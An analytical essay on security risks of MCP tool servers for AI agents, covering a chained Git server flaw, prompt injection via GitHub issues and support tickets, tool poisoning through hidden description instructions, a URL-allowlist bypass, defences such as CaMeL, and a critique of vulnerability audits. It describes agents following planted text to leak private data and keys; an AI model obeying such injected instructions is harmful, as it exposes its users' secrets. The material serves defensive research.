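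Each mistake is ordinary, and a reviewer could fix it with a few lines of code. Together they let an attacker turn a private folder, such as the one that holds a user's login keys, into a repository and then use the server's other tools to read the files into the model's context. Cyata, which sells security products for agents, notes that another tool would still have to send the files to the attacker.

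To run code, an attacker also needed the agent to have a way to write files, such as Anthropic's filesystem server or the file-writing feature built into many code editors. Git can run a chosen command on files as the user adds them to the next commit, and it reads that command from a settings file inside the repository. Planted text could therefore lead an agent to create a repository, write the settings with the file tool and add a file, and Git would then run the attacker's command. The file tool and Git's feature both worked as intended.

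Separate tests of each server would probably have missed this. In remarks to The Register, reproduced in Briefly's *Anthropic quietly fixed flaws in its Git MCP server*, Yarden Porat of Cyata said that each server might look safe in isolation but that the Git and filesystem servers together make a "toxic combination". Porat also said there was no sign that attackers had used the flaws.

The combination also seems to have affected how Anthropic judged the reports. Cyata first reported the unchecked paths and the reading of private files on 24 June 2025. The report was marked "informative" the next day, which in bug-bounty programmes generally means that it needs no immediate action. A second report on 6 July described the `git_diff` flaw and the route to code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December. The second report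 contained both a new flaw and the combination, so it is unclear which changed the decision. But the unchecked paths, initially marked "informative", later received their own CVE numbers.

Attackers have long combined bugs, and system administrators know that two harmless programs can be dangerous together. But an attacker usually needs some access to the machine to pass the result of one program to the next. An agent passes results between tools as part of its normal work, and the user chose the combination by installing both tools.

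### The comparison with cross-site attacks

People who consider these flaws ordinary bugs can reply that web applications have for decades received hostile input through trusted intermediaries. In the two best-known examples, the intermediary is the victim's browser.

In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker puts code in something a website stores, such as a comment. The site sends the comment to later visitors, whose browsers run the code with each visitor's login. In cross-site request forgery, a user who is logged in to a bank opens the attacker's page in the same browser. The page makes the browser send the bank a request. The browser attaches the user's login automatically, so the bank treats the request as the customer's.

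In both attacks, a stranger's text passes through a program the victim trusts and takes effect with the victim's permissions, without the stranger connecting to the victim's machine. Trend Micro itself compares the planted ticket to stored cross-site scripting. Web pages have also reached programs on a user's computer, as in the DNS rebinding attack on the Figma server. Attackers have therefore long reached bugs through intermediaries and used victims' permissions. Web developers learned to deal with both problems, and tool developers could do the same.

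The web repairs, however, depend on an intermediary that follows fixed rules. If a site encodes the special characters in a comment, browsers display an attacker's code as text instead of running it. A site can also block forged requests by putting an unpredictable value in its forms that the attacker's page cannot supply. Nobody has an equally reliable way to mark text so that a model treats it only as data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore advises against treating prompt injection as a form of code injection and prefers to describe a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a passage that The Record quotes, the agency wrote that parameterised queries can properly prevent SQL injection, but that there may never be an equivalent for prompt injection.

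The lack of a cure for prompt injection matters less to tool server developers than it may seem. Web developers can't stop attackers from sending hostile requests either, so they check every value at the server, and the same check works for tool servers. Without a cure, the main consequence is that servers nobody has repaired will keep receiving hostile arguments.

Browsers also generally stop a script from one site from reading another site's pages, even when the same person has both open. Browser makers added that rule after early experience with the web. The usual MCP host has no comparable barrier between tools, and adding one would defeat much of the purpose of installing several, which is to let the agent move work between them. The Git case depended on the agent's ability to do this.

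A browser also sends only what the attacker's page specifies, so the attacker must know the target's address and what requests it accepts. A model can read the descriptions of its tools and adapt a general request to them. In the attack through the job advertisement, the researchers asked in English for an email address to be changed, and the model looked up the tables and wrote the SQL. This ability would make unfamiliar systems easier to attack, but the other published demonstrations provide little support for that claim. The text planted to attack aws-mcp-server named the tool and the server, and the attackers in the TicketOracle tests supplied the exact address they wanted.

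An attacker can also combine the old and new attacks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a scenario they constructed from reports about AI browsers, in which a forged request writes a false payment address into an assistant's long-term memory. When the user asks for payment details, perhaps weeks later, the assistant retrieves the attacker's address. An ordinary check on the request's origin would prevent this, but a user who discovered the false payment would have little reason to suspect a web page they visited weeks earlier.

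The claim that agents make ordinary bugs more dangerous is convincing for local tools whose agent also uses other tools and reads text from strangers, but weak for servers that were already open to the network. Fixing the server removes most of the added danger, except in tools that take a whole program or query as their argument. If a developer left the bug in `show_changes` alone because only Ana could call it, they have good reason to fix it before she lets an agent review other people's code.

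## The case that some of the risk is new

Some attacks on agents succeed even when the tool server has no bug. Researchers who emphasize these attacks generally accept that unsafe shell calls and unchecked paths are old mistakes with known fixes. They argue that a correct server still carries out every valid request, and that an attacker can lead a model to make valid requests the user never wanted. No change to the server's code would remove that risk.

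Ana's repaired `show_changes` passes the branch name to Git without a shell and accepts only letters, digits and a few harmless symbols. Suppose her copy of the project has an unpublished branch, `security/login-fix`, which fixes a vulnerability she hasn't announced yet. A stranger proposes a change and writes in its description that reviewers should also look at any branch with "security" in its name and paste the differences into their review. The agent lists the branches, calls `show_changes` with `security/login-fix` and includes the differences in its review on the project's public page, where anyone can read about the vulnerability before Ana's users have the fix.

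The name passed the allow-list because it is a valid branch name that Ana may use every day. The developer could block it, but Ana needs that branch, and the next stranger would ask for a different one. The server can't distinguish Ana's requests from the stranger's because a tool call has no field for where an argument came from.

### A GitHub issue and a support ticket

Researchers have shown attacks like this on two widely used servers. One is the official server for GitHub, a website where programmers store code and track work on it. GitHub repositories can be private or public, and anyone can file an issue (a short report or request) on a public one.

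For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Milanta and Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs set up a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. They filed an issue on the public repository and put instructions in its text. Acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent Anthropic model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

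Invariant Labs announced this as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server. But Milanta and Beurer-Kellner also write that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub alone can't fix the problem with a patch. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, an independent news report from heise online, agrees that the attack uses no bug and explains that the server could open the private repositories because it worked through the user's account. The functions for listing issues, reading files and opening pull requests all worked as intended, and the account's owner was authorized to use them.

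The other case involves Supabase, a database service. The security company General Analysis described a developer who asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the company's explanation that the agent used an account named `service_role`. That account bypasses row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each user may see. *When AI Has Root*, by the security vendor Pomerium, gives the text of the ticket, which contained instructions for the agent to read the table `integration_tokens` and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent did so, and the customer who had filed the ticket could then read secret tokens that programs use to log in to other services.

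Supabase responded in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*. The company writes that no customer has reported a leak through MCP and that its row-level security still works, but concedes that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. It found that adding warnings to query results and using a second model to spot dangerous content both reduced the risk without removing it. Its read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. However, Supabase still regards prompt injection as the main danger in that mode, and an agent with an email or web tool could send the data out another way.

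Using the `service_role` account can fairly be called an ordinary mistake, since web developers learned long ago not to give an administrator's account to a program that handles strangers' messages. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the user tptacek compared Supabase's filters to cleaning up a stranger's code before running it, which "has never, ever worked", and asked why the MCP server should be the security boundary at all.

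The GitHub case is harder to explain this way. The agent had only its owner's normal access, which people routinely give their tools. The owner could have prevented the theft by issuing a credential that covered only the public repository, but would have had to foresee that letting the agent read a bug report about a game could expose a salary.

### Instructions in a tool's description

In tool poisoning, the attacker writes the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gives the example of a tool named `add`, which correctly adds two numbers but also takes a text argument, `sidenote`. Its description contains instructions for the model to read the user's private key and Cursor's settings file, which may hold credentials for other servers, and to pass both as `sidenote` without mentioning it. Cursor's agent followed these instructions. The user had to confirm the call, but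 the confirmation box didn't show the whole argument, so the key was hidden.

The researchers then connected a second, trusted server that could send emails. In the description of `add`, they wrote that all emails must go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker. A poisoned tool can therefore do harm without running, because the model reads every description before it chooses any tool. A server's operator can also change a description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs compares this to the older problem of malicious updates to software packages, and recommends that hosts store a fingerprint of each description and refuse any that has changed.

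In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 20 model configurations with 1,348 attacks of this kind, written for 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model openly refused fewer than 3% of them. Instructions copied from older prompt-injection tests had almost no effect when the researchers put them in a tool's description. An effective description also needed to specify when the instruction applied and give a plausible reason for it.

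Newer models have only partly reduced the problem. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tools that web pages offer to agents. With the later models, the success rate of attacks based on a description's wording fell from 74% to 59% in one condition and from 35% to 17% in another, but stayed at 36% in a third. The software around the model also matters. In tests from July 2026, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) found that 4.6% of attacks succeeded in agents built with the framework AG2 and 24.1% in agents built with LlamaIndex, using the same 18 models.

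For a local server, tool poisoning adds less risk than these figures suggest. A malicious local server already runs with the user's privileges, so it can read the private key without a model's help. The attack matters more when the server runs remotely or in a sandbox, because the server then can't access the user's files directly but the host's other tools can. An audit that searches server code for weaknesses would find nothing wrong with `add`, though anyone who read the tool's full description would notice the problem.

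### Willison's three conditions

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has a simple test for when such attacks can steal data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker can control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

GitHub's server provided all three by itself. In Supabase's case, the way out for the data was a ticket the customer could read. Ana's agent has all three once it can read her unpublished branches, open strangers' proposals and post reviews.

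Willison objects that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. A company that sells a complete assistant can respond to a reported attack by blocking the route it used to send data out, and most of these companies have done so. No company can do this for users who combined the tools themselves. Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

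The test covers theft but not damage. In Pedro and colleagues' attack through a job advertisement, the model changed a user's email address in the database without sending any data out. An agent that can read a stranger's text and delete files is dangerous even if it has no outside connection.

### Why a model can't separate data from instructions

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains why he expects prompt injection to outlast SQL injection. He starts with how a database works. The database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Parameterised queries work because the engine can keep instructions and data apart.

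A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far. Suppose a recruiter's program uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. Developers can train the model to give such instructions less weight, mark the CV as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. David C objects that all these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself doesn't have, so they make an attack less likely without ruling it out. He advises developers to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds, and not to use a model where they couldn't accept the remaining risk.

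One reply is that this is the confused deputy problem that Hardy described in 1988. His remedy was the capability, a reference that names a file and carries the permission to use it. If Tymshare's compiler had required users to pass it a capability for their output file, they could not have pointed it at the billing records, because they held no capability for those.

David C accepts the comparison but thinks it helps less than it seems to, because programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but not a model. The compiler acted on its user's actual request, and its only mistake was about permission. A model that reads a planted issue may also get its user's request wrong. Hardy's remedy would still protect the billing file, but not a file that the user is allowed to delete.

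People who believe the risk is new can also point to MITRE's list of weaknesses, which now includes entries for what goes into a model and what comes out. CWE-1426 is titled "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", according to Gurple's *Prompt Injection*, a cross-reference table of security catalogues. CWE-1427 covers input. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines it as building prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's directions. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) dates the entry to 19 November 2024, the month Anthropic released MCP.

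MITRE's *CWE-1427* is weak evidence of a new risk, because a new entry shows that people who file vulnerabilities wanted a separate category. Its definition follows the pattern of the older injection entries, with a language model in place of the shell or the database. It has the same grade as CWE-78, the entry for operating system command injection. That grade is for weaknesses mostly independent of any one technology, although the definition of CWE-1427 names large language models.

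CWE-1427 fits some cases well. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists a flaw in GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to get the contents of a private issue. GitLab controlled the product and released fixed versions. The entry fits the GitHub attack badly because the host, not GitHub's server, builds the prompt. Any host that lets a model read issues would be equally at fault. CIRCL, Luxembourg's centre for computer incidents, counts only 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, a tiny fraction of the number under CWE-78. CWE-1427 is newer and has had less time to collect cases, but attacks that involve no faulty product are also hard to file under any entry.

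### What each repair stops

Repairs to a server's code and limits on an agent deal with different attacks, as a comparison of the main ones makes clear.

| Repair | Harmful string in an argument | Valid call that the user didn't want | Poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query | Stops SQL injection if the developer wrote the query | No effect | No effect |
| Argument list and allow-list | Stops shell commands and unwanted options | No effect unless the list excludes the target | No effect |
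| Sandbox around the server | Confines the damage | No effect on services that the server needs | No effect on the host's other tools |
| Narrower permissions | Limit the damage | Stop it if the target is out of reach | Limit what the agent can read or send |
| Separating the plan from the data | Doesn't clean the argument | Stops planted text from adding calls | No effect if the system trusts descriptions |
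| User approval | Works if the user spots the string | Works if the user questions a normal-looking call | Works if the host shows the whole argument |

The first three repairs are precise and take little effort, but they do almost nothing against the GitHub attack. The other three can affect it, though each has a drawback or a gap that researchers have begun to measure.

Invariant Labs, which sells tools for enforcing limits on agents' permissions, suggests a rule that an agent may work with only one repository per session. That would have stopped Invariant's own attack, but it would also block any task that involves two repositories. It wouldn't have protected Ana, whose public and unpublished branches share a repository. David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model that reads someone's text is then limited to that person's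 permissions. Ana's agent would lose access to `security/login-fix` as soon as it opened the stranger's description.

Strict limits can make an agent much less useful. *RATION* (2026) describes Progent as a system that checks each tool call against fixed rules about tools and their arguments. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to a coding agent that writes its own shell commands, and allowed only operations that followed from the user's task. Usefulness fell by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which it was measured. The paper limits this result to its own adaptation. It is also much harder to write a rule for a shell, which can run any command, than for `show_changes`, which takes a single branch name.

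Users can instead restrict what leaves the system, the part of the trifecta that Willison considers easiest to remove. In June 2026 he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests ChatGPT can make but doesn't try to keep planted text out. Such limits can leave gaps. Willison also reported that Ayush Paul got round a rule that let Claude open only certain web addresses, including links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet and had the model spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic has since closed the gap. Limits can also make an agent less useful. In the GitHub attack, the data left through a pull request, and a coding agent that can't open pull requests can't do part of its job.

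Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, the best-known design for separating planning from the reading of untrusted text, in 2025. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning", after the idea that Hardy favoured. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted text but can't call tools. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks that record against the security rules before each tool call.

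The plan for Ana's review would be to fetch the proposal, get the differences for its branch, have the second model summarise them, and then post the summary. The stranger's description can't add a call to this plan, though it can still distort the summary. If the plan lets the second model take the branch name from the description, the stranger can still choose `security/login-fix`. Then only a rule about where that branch's contents may go would prevent the leak.

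Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how well CaMeL works when several agents cooperate. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models. Without CaMeL, 12.9% succeeded on average, ranging from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to none for GPT-5.5. With CaMeL in every agent, the average fell to 0.2%. The researchers warn that the result for GPT-5.5 doesn't mean it is immune, because attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every leading model in larger tests.

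The 0.2% came from a flaw in how agents pass messages to each other. In the researchers' demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants. A second agent reads the database, where an attacker has planted a request to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent pastes the summary, including the planted request, into its message to a third agent that sends notifications. The third agent treats that message as its user's instruction and emails the data. After the researchers made agents pass instructions and data as separate arguments, no attack succeeded. The same flaw could occur in any tool server whose tool is itself an agent.

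CaMeL's effect on task performance varies by benchmark. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, it kept performance comparable on AgentDojo. But on a benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The extra separation they added between agents lowered the share by another 3.2 points. Developers must also describe in advance what every tool returns, because the planning model never receives the results.

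CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a poisoned description would go straight to the model that writes the plan. Its design is also a poor fit for agents that write free-form shell commands. *INFUSE* built a simplified version for such an agent, and the attacks succeeded about as often as before.

**Approval.** In the GitHub attack, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call by default. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner expect many users to choose "Always Allow" anyway, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* repeats their suspicion. A later experiment by Anthropic suggests that asking every time wouldn't help much. Willison reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had 1,053 paid developers work with its coding agent and replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused.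 Anthropic's "auto mode", in which software judges the actions instead, would have blocked 89%.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode. Willison would like independent confirmation. He thinks an attack could still work if the instructions for testing a piece of software told the agent to run a malicious package first. Running a package before a test is normal, so neither a person nor a program would have an obvious reason to object. Attacks that use valid calls are generally hard to spot for the same reason. A careful user might notice a semicolon in an address, but a request to read one's own repository looks normal.

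### Who should fix MCP's command launching

A dispute in 2026 concerned a risk in MCP's own libraries. To start a local server, a host runs a command from its settings. Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs), which many developers build on, provide the function for this. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that many applications let outsiders influence those settings, and that whoever controls the settings can run any command. OX Security, which sells security products, traces the problem to the SDKs in every supported programming language and considers it a design decision by Anthropic rather than a traditional coding error.

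The basic behaviour is not in dispute, but its scale is less certain. OX Security cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Downloads show how widely people use the SDKs, but an application is in danger only if someone untrusted can change its settings. Smimite's *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* also finds the technical result narrower than the headline. OX Security lists ten affected products but only nine distinct CVE numbers, because one appears twice. In six of the ten, the attacker went through the product's own web interface. The code editor Windsurf was the only product in which planted text reached the command without any action by the user.

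OX Security asked Anthropic to change the design. It says Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected" and that developers were responsible for checking what they passed in. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* also reports that Anthropic declined to issue a patch. Python's manual likewise makes developers responsible for checking input when they use `shell=True`. A function for starting programs has to start the program it is given, and the mistake in most of the listed products is the familiar one of letting a stranger's text reach a command. OX Security counters that it had already made more than 30 separate disclosures, while a change in the SDKs would protect every application that adopted the new version.

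flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists the changes it proposed. The SDKs would start only servers described in a manifest, block high-risk programs by default and require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using changeable arguments. Marketplaces would also have to demand signed manifests. OX Security's own list shows a weakness in the plan to block programs. One product, Upsonic, already had an allow-list, and attackers could get round it through the arguments of `npx` and `npm`, two programs that download and run other people's code. Many local servers start through `npx`, so blocking it would stop legitimate servers as well. The "dangerous mode" switch would cost developers less, though it would help only those who stopped to ask why they needed it. Anthropic could no longer settle the matter for MCP as a whole, since it had given the protocol to the Linux Foundation's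 Agentic AI Foundation the previous December.

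## What the audits counted and how they sorted it

The claim that most known flaws in tool servers are of old kinds rests on audits of public servers, but the audits' figures differ so much that they can hardly be measuring the same thing. The security vendor Equixly reported in a post, *MCP Servers* (2025), that 43% of the implementations it tested had command injection flaws. Three months later, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* that only 7.2% of open-source servers had flaws of any kind, and command injection isn't among the eight kinds they list.

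### The main audits

Other companies have published their own figures. Endor Labs, which published Kennedy's article, examined 2,614 MCP implementations for a 2025 report. BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 publicly exposed servers for server-side request forgery (SSRF). Sentinel Engine, a site that grades MCP servers, dates the disclosure to January 2026. Oliveira and Fiser searched more than 19,000 open-source repositories for Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*. Munio, which makes a scanner for tool servers, connected to 763 of them in March 2026.

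Researchers without a product to sell followed in the summer of 2026. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai got 37,288 servers running and tested eight scanners on them (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, attacked 414 live servers on the public internet for *Exposed by Design*.

In the table, "vendor" marks companies that sell security products.

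| Audit | Date | Sample | Method | What counted | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equixly (vendor) | March 2025 | Popular servers, number not given | Security assessment | A flaw in a tested server | Command injection 43%, SSRF 30%, path traversal 22%, other 5% |
| Hasan and colleagues | June 2025 | 1,899 open-source servers, with smaller groups for the scans | General code scanner, plus an MCP scanner on 73 servers | A scanner alert | Any general flaw 7.2%, exposed credentials 3.6%, tool poisoning 5.5% |
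| Endor Labs (vendor) | 2025 | 2,614 implementations | Code analysis | Use of a sensitive function | File operations 82%, code injection 67%, command injection 34% |
| BlueRock (vendor) | January 2026 | More than 7,000 exposed servers | Scan | Unrestricted fetching of addresses | SSRF 36.7% |
| Oliveira and Fiser (vendor) | Data to October 2025 | More than 19,000 repositories | AI search, then a check of the results | An exploitable flaw | 3.1% to 8.6% of repositories (estimate) |
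| Munio (vendor) | March 2026 | 763 servers that need no login | Scan over a live connection | A match with a rule | "Exploitable" findings 31%, risky combinations of tools about 46% |
| An and colleagues | July 2026 | 37,288 running servers | Eight scanners | An alert from at least one | 96.89%, with single scanners from 0.54% to 80.04% |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 internet-facing servers | Live testing | A reportable vulnerability | 68 vulnerabilities in all |

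The spread in estimates isn't explained by vendors' gains from alarming their readers. One of the lowest estimates comes from Trend Micro, a vendor, and the highest comes from university researchers, who published it to show how little such a figure means.

### One sample, three rates

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 tool servers to find out how many have command injection flaws. A search of the code shows that 340 make shell calls. The researcher traces the data in those servers and finds 60 in which a tool argument reaches the call. The researcher then attacks all 60 in a test environment and succeeds against 25. The researcher could honestly report a rate of 34%, 6% or 2.5%, depending on what counts as a flaw.

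Most of the 280 servers that drop out at the first step run a fixed command, such as a check for the installed version of Git. The 35 that drop out at the second are harder to classify. Some check the argument in a way the tracing missed, and some could be exploited by a more patient attacker. Others won't start without a password for an outside service, so nobody could test them. The number of vulnerable servers is therefore between 25 and 60, if the tracing found every path.

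The researcher could also report command injection as a share of flaws instead of a share of servers. If the tests turn up 25 flaws of other kinds, command injection makes up 50% of the total.

CloudTweaks (2026) carefully reproduces Endor Labs' wording, reporting that 82% of the implementations "use" file operations prone to path traversal, 67% use functions related to code injection and 34% use functions related to command injection. Ana's repaired `show_changes` would probably still count towards the 34%, because it starts Git through Python's *subprocess*. Patch Day Alert, a security blog, keeps "use" for the first two figures but treats use as vulnerability in the third, writing that 34% of the implementations "are vulnerable to command injection".

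BlueRock's figure is also closer to the first step than the last. OpenClawAI reports that 36.7% of the servers were vulnerable, but Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* describes what they shared as "unbounded network fetch behavior". A web-fetching tool is supposed to fetch the addresses the model gives it, so an argument reaches the sink by design. The danger depends on whether the server refuses internal addresses and whether anything valuable can be reached through them. On Amazon's cloud, a newer version of the credential service gives stronger protection, though Petri adds that most machines still rely on the old one.

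Oliveira and Fiser went furthest towards the last step. They had an AI system search the repositories for flaws and concluded that only 4.1% of the flaws it reported were exploitable. Most of the exploitable ones were SQL injection, remote code execution or path traversal.

Equixly's 43% may not be a rate per server. Its post says that 43% of tested implementations contained command injection, but the post's four percentages add up to exactly 100. If they were independent rates, a server with two flaws would count twice and a server with none wouldn't count, so a total of 100 would be a coincidence. Equixly may have reported shares of all the flaws it found, like the 50% in the example, or sorted each server by its worst flaw. Readers can't check because the post doesn't give a sample size, so the 43% shouldn't be compared directly with the 34% or the 7.2%.

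### Which servers went into the sample

Two more vendors reported very different rates of path traversal. Enkrypt AI found it in 19% of 1,000 servers, and Securin found it in 1,219 of 2,518, or 48%. Equixly's figure was 22%. The vendors probably defined the weakness differently, and they also audited different servers.

Public listings are a poor guide to what people run. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covered six marketplaces for MCP servers, found that more than half of the projects were abandoned or of little value. An and colleagues collected 113,927 servers and had 64,611 left after removing duplicates. One template appeared 537 times. If it contained a flaw, an audit that counted every listing would record that flaw 537 times, even though a single careless developer might be responsible.

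Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 servers, but their percentages imply a sample of about 583. They report 42 servers with flaws as 7.2% of the sample, and 385 servers in their code quality figures as 66%. The scanner found more than five flaws in each of five servers. All five were larger products that had added MCP to existing features, and 85% of their flaws were in YAML configuration files, so those flaws are weak evidence of how people write tools.

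The samples of live servers have gaps too. Munio could connect only to servers that need no login, a bias it acknowledges. An and colleagues got 57.7% of their candidates running and lost many that depend on outside accounts or special equipment. Padilla found 640 servers over four rounds of measurement in July 2026, and 41.6% of them had disappeared by the next round, which took place within three days.

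Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the servers he tested lacked OAuth, the login flow that MCP recommends but doesn't require. A server that offers public weather data may not need OAuth, so this figure isn't a flaw rate. OAuth would matter a great deal for the 687 tools in his sample that let a caller run shell commands without access controls. The 68 reportable vulnerabilities would affect at most 16% of the servers, and fewer if some servers had several.

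The audits appear to conflict on whether popular servers are safer. Sentinel Engine gave its top grade to 26 of the 28 popular servers it graded. An and colleagues found that at least one of eight scanners flagged 97.66% of the servers with at least 5,000 stars (bookmarks on GitHub) and 96.27% of those with none. Because nearly every server was flagged, this measure can't distinguish good servers from bad ones.

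Some counts cover possible malice rather than coding mistakes. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, looked for servers whose developers might intend harm. Its *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) reports that nearly 8% of the repositories were suspicious. Adding that figure to a rate of accidental flaws would mix two different problems.

### How often the scanners are right

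Most of the large audits depend on automatic scanners, and An and colleagues tested how reliable these are. The eight scanners disagreed widely. For command execution alone, the share of servers flagged ranged from 0.19% to 31.92%, depending on the scanner. On average, 15.66% of the servers flagged by at least one of two scanners were flagged by both. No server was flagged by all eight.

The researchers then picked 100 of the flagged servers. Two reviewers checked each alert against the code and, where they could, against the running server. They upheld 276 of the 685 alerts, or 40%. Weighting each scanner equally, an average of 45.53% of a scanner's alerts were correct. Some errors were crude, such as a warning about leaked credentials based only on an input field named "token".

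An and colleagues measured what the scanners missed by running them on 38 servers, each with one of ten published vulnerabilities. On average, the scanners caught 24.17% of the cases. The scanner mcp-gateway, which had the best record in the first test with 31 of 32 alerts correct, caught none. MCPScan, which reads the source code, caught 26 of the 35 it could be tested on, but more than half of its alerts were wrong.

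False alarms raise a scanner's count of vulnerable servers, while missed servers lower it. Suppose a scanner flags 100 servers, 40 of them correctly, and catches only a quarter of all the vulnerable servers. There must then be 160 vulnerable servers, so the scanner reports too few even though most of its alerts are wrong. These numbers are only an illustration, since An and colleagues measured the two rates on different servers, but they show why subtracting the false alarms is not enough to correct a scanner's rate.

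Smaller manual checks also found that false alarms are common. GetCommit's *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found* describes 862 findings from a home-made scanner, most of them wrong. The scanner had nearly missed the real vulnerabilities. In April 2026, AppSec Santa ran two scanners on 33 servers and judged 6 of 27 detections genuine. Many of the rest came from rules that flagged ordinary tool descriptions as threats.

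An and colleagues accepted an alert if they could show that unsafe data reached a dangerous operation, which corresponds to the 60 servers in the example. Oliveira and Fiser's 4.1% refers to flaws that someone could exploit. This stricter test may explain part of the gap between 40% and 4.1%, as may the different tools that produced the alerts.

### The rules decide which classes appear

A more basic problem with the finding that most flaws are old is that scanners mostly look for old kinds of flaw. A scanner compares a program with a list of patterns, and whoever writes a pattern usually assigns it a CWE number. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), for example, used tools such as CodeQL, which searches code with written queries, and sorted the results by CWE. Nearly everything such a scan finds will belong to an old class, even if the code also contains many new kinds of flaw.

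The confirmed flaws are real despite this objection. A server that runs a stranger's command has a command injection flaw, whatever else the scanner missed. But a scanner that couldn't have found other kinds of flaws can't show that old classes make up most of the risk.

Scanners with rules for agent-specific problems find them. Munio has a rule for tools that are safe separately but form a dangerous path when an agent uses them together. This rule produced about 7,400 findings, while the group Munio calls exploitable, which combines command injection, path traversal, SSRF and prompt injection, had about 2,300. By that count, the newer kind of risk is about three times as common. But a dangerous combination, like Endor Labs' sensitive functions, is only a potential problem, and one server with many tools can contain many such combinations.

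MCP scanners miss most problems they have no rules for. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers built 120 malicious servers covering 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan, which Invariant Labs made to detect tool poisoning and similar attacks, caught 4 of the 120 servers.

The best-known figure on the other side comes from Hasan and colleagues, who report in their abstract eight distinct vulnerabilities, "only three of which overlap with traditional software vulnerabilities". They compared the eight with lists of the most common flaws in Python packages, JavaScript packages, and scripts that configure servers. A kind of flaw "overlaps" if it appears on any of the three lists, so the other five are not necessarily new.

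The three that overlap are exposed credentials, authentication problems and poor input checks. The other five are missing access control, overly loose rules about which websites may connect, poor resource management, insecure connections and unsafe file creation. All eight are familiar to web developers. Hasan and colleagues linked each one to entries in the CWE list, and the general-purpose scanner they used, SonarQube, found all eight with its ordinary rules.

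Even the comparison with the three lists requires some judgement. The researchers treated insecure connections as having no match, although the list for configuration scripts includes unencrypted web connections and weak encryption. If those count as a match, four of the eight overlap.

Counting affected servers instead of types changes the result again. On a base of 583 servers, the percentages correspond to about 21 with exposed credentials, 3 with authentication problems and 1 with poor input checks. The three overlapping types therefore account for about 25 cases, and the other five types for about 26. Some servers are counted more than once, since only 42 had any flaw. The non-overlapping types make up five of the eight types but only about half of the cases. If a flaw counts as old when it has a CWE entry, every case is old.

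Tool poisoning is the only kind of flaw in the study that is specific to agents, and SonarQube didn't find it. To look for it, the researchers ran mcp-scan on a sample of 83 servers. The program worked on 60 at first and on 73 after its developers fixed it. It reported possible tool poisoning in 4 of the 73 (5.5%). Hasan and colleagues write that tool poisoning is therefore more prevalent than exposed credentials, at 3.6%. Four cases are too few to support that ranking, because with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

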